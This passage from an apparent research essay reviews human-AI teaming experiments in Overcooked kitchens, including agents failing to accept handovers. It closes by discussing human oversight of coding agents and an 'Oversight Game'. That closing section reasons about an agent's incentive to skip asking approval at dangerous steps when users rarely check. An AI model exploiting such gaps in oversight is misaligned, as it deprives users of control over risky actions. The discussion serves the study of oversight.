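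In Working/Broken with the charge for attending, a fast-adapting AI agent would also let the human player lead. If a person kept ignoring its questions, the agent would soon act alone, and the person would get 20 instead of 15. But because each player has only two actions, someone who starts at (ask, attend) must go through a mismatch before the agent adapts, and might give up first.

### Falling in with the machine's routine

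An AI agent that does not adapt can end up leading, even if its routine is poor. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this in the ring-shaped Overcooked kitchen with an agent released by Carroll and colleagues. A person first tried to pass ingredients across the central counter, which saves walking. The agent froze for about 80 per cent of the remaining game, and the team scored 0. When the person gave up on this and walked clockwise as the agent did, each fetching their own ingredients, the team scored 40.

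Following the agent was the person's better response because it yielded 40 rather than 0. Paleja and colleagues considered the routine inferior to passing, but the person could not make passing work alone. The demonstration shows how someone can get stuck in a machine's routine, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

Paleja and colleagues also designed a kitchen to reward cooperation. Soups with mixed ingredients score more, and the cooks can exchange ingredients across a counter. Two programs scored 408 when they shared ingredients and 306 when they worked separately. An agent trained by fictitious co-play, the method of Strouse and colleagues, averaged 295 with its simulated partner. Paleja and colleagues suspect that training with random partners taught it to be self-reliant. Training with weak partners seemed to make this method robust in earlier trials, but it may also have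 taught the agent not to rely on a partner.

Fifty people then took part in an experiment, ten in each of five conditions. They played four rounds in this kitchen and four in one where a barrier forced the cooks to pass things. One group played with the co-play agent. The other four played with an agent that followed a small decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions leading to an action. Between rounds, one of these groups could edit the tree, one saw a version the program had updated, one saw a tree that never changed, and one saw no tree.

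In the kitchen with optional cooperation, no group came near 408. Teams improved significantly over the four rounds only if the person could edit the tree or the program updated it (p < 0.01 for each). Simply seeing the tree brought no measurable benefit. The co-play agent still scored significantly higher than the trees that people could not edit, but it had started with an advantage, averaging 295 in simulation compared with the tree agent's 171.

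Editing the tree lets a person change the agent's policy instead of just responding to it. The results suggest that people can do this, but ten people per condition and four rounds per kitchen are too few to show whether such teams would eventually move to the better routine. Participants rated the editing tool 58 on average, with a standard deviation of 28, so it did not suit everyone.

### A good score without cooperation

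A team can score well without its members working together, because a capable person can make up for an idle partner. Biswas and colleagues therefore measure cooperation by counting how often one player's action makes the other's possible. They describe each action by the conditions it requires and the conditions it changes. If one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up, the first action has created a condition that the second required.

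Such a pair of actions counts as constructive only if the object also ends up as part of the goal, for example in a delivered soup, and no player gets it back in the same state. These conditions exclude cooks who keep handing each other an onion without making soup.

The researchers recruited 36 students, five of them for a pilot, and paired them with four kinds of agent trained to work with unfamiliar partners. In the open kitchen, either cook could make soup alone. In the divided kitchen, they had to pass things. With 20 points per soup, the average results work out as follows:

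| Agent | Open: score | Open: constructive handovers per soup | Divided: score | Divided: constructive handovers per soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 0.5 | 56.9 | 4.0 |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.4 | 44.1 | 3.9 |
| HSP | 41.1 | 0.7 | 60.6 | 4.0 |
| FCP | 22.6 | 0.9 | 35.3 | 4.0 |

In the open kitchen, the agent with the best score had only one constructive handover for every two soups, and scores were only weakly correlated with constructive handovers (r = 0.19). The correlation was 0.81 in the divided kitchen, but that is less informative than it looks, because the number of handovers there largely reflects the number of soups made. A soup needs three onions and a dish, so a divided team has to make four handovers per soup, and every agent averaged almost exactly four.

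The agents also often failed to take what people offered. In the open kitchen, between 70 and 98 per cent of the actions that could have started a handover led to no handover, depending on the agent, compared with around 40 per cent in the divided kitchen. Some of these actions were probably not offers, since a person may put down an onion just to free their hands. But the agents also ignored a scripted partner that consistently left onions for them. With this partner, COLE averaged 0.6 constructive handovers, when full cooperation would have produced 4.4.

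Biswas and colleagues attribute this to how agents learn. Passing an onion saves time only if the other cook collects it, while working alone succeeds with almost any partner. An agent that rarely meets a cooperative partner early in training may never learn to pass things, even if doing so would raise the team's score.

Two cooks working independently may be the best team available in some kitchens, so a low count of handovers is not always a failure. In preliminary training runs, the researchers added a reward for constructive handovers. The agents made more of them but scored about the same. The extra handovers might still help a person who wants to cooperate, but these runs did not include people.

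### Approving and interrupting

None of these experiments gave people the Oversight Game's choice between trusting an AI agent and overseeing it. Users of coding agents make a similar choice when they review each action, let actions run automatically or interrupt the agent. Their mistakes can also have more serious consequences than those in the experiments, where people missed a soup or lost a few cents.

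A high approval rate would not show that users have stopped paying attention. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 50 of them dangerous. A user who reads every request and refuses only the dangerous ones approves 95 per cent. A user who refuses 50 at random also approves 95 per cent, but stops only two or three of the dangerous ones. The agent's incentive to ask at a dangerous step depends on how likely the user is to check that step, which is very different for these two users.

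In the Oversight Game, the human player cannot stop an agent that goes ahead without asking, but the user of a coding agent often can. Someone who switches to automatic approval may still be watching and ready to step in. More automatic approval could therefore mean that users are moving towards the unsafe equilibrium, that they have found a way to oversee the agent with less effort, or that the agent now makes fewer dangerous requests. To tell these explanations apart, a developer would need to know which actions were dangerous and how many of them the user stopped in time.
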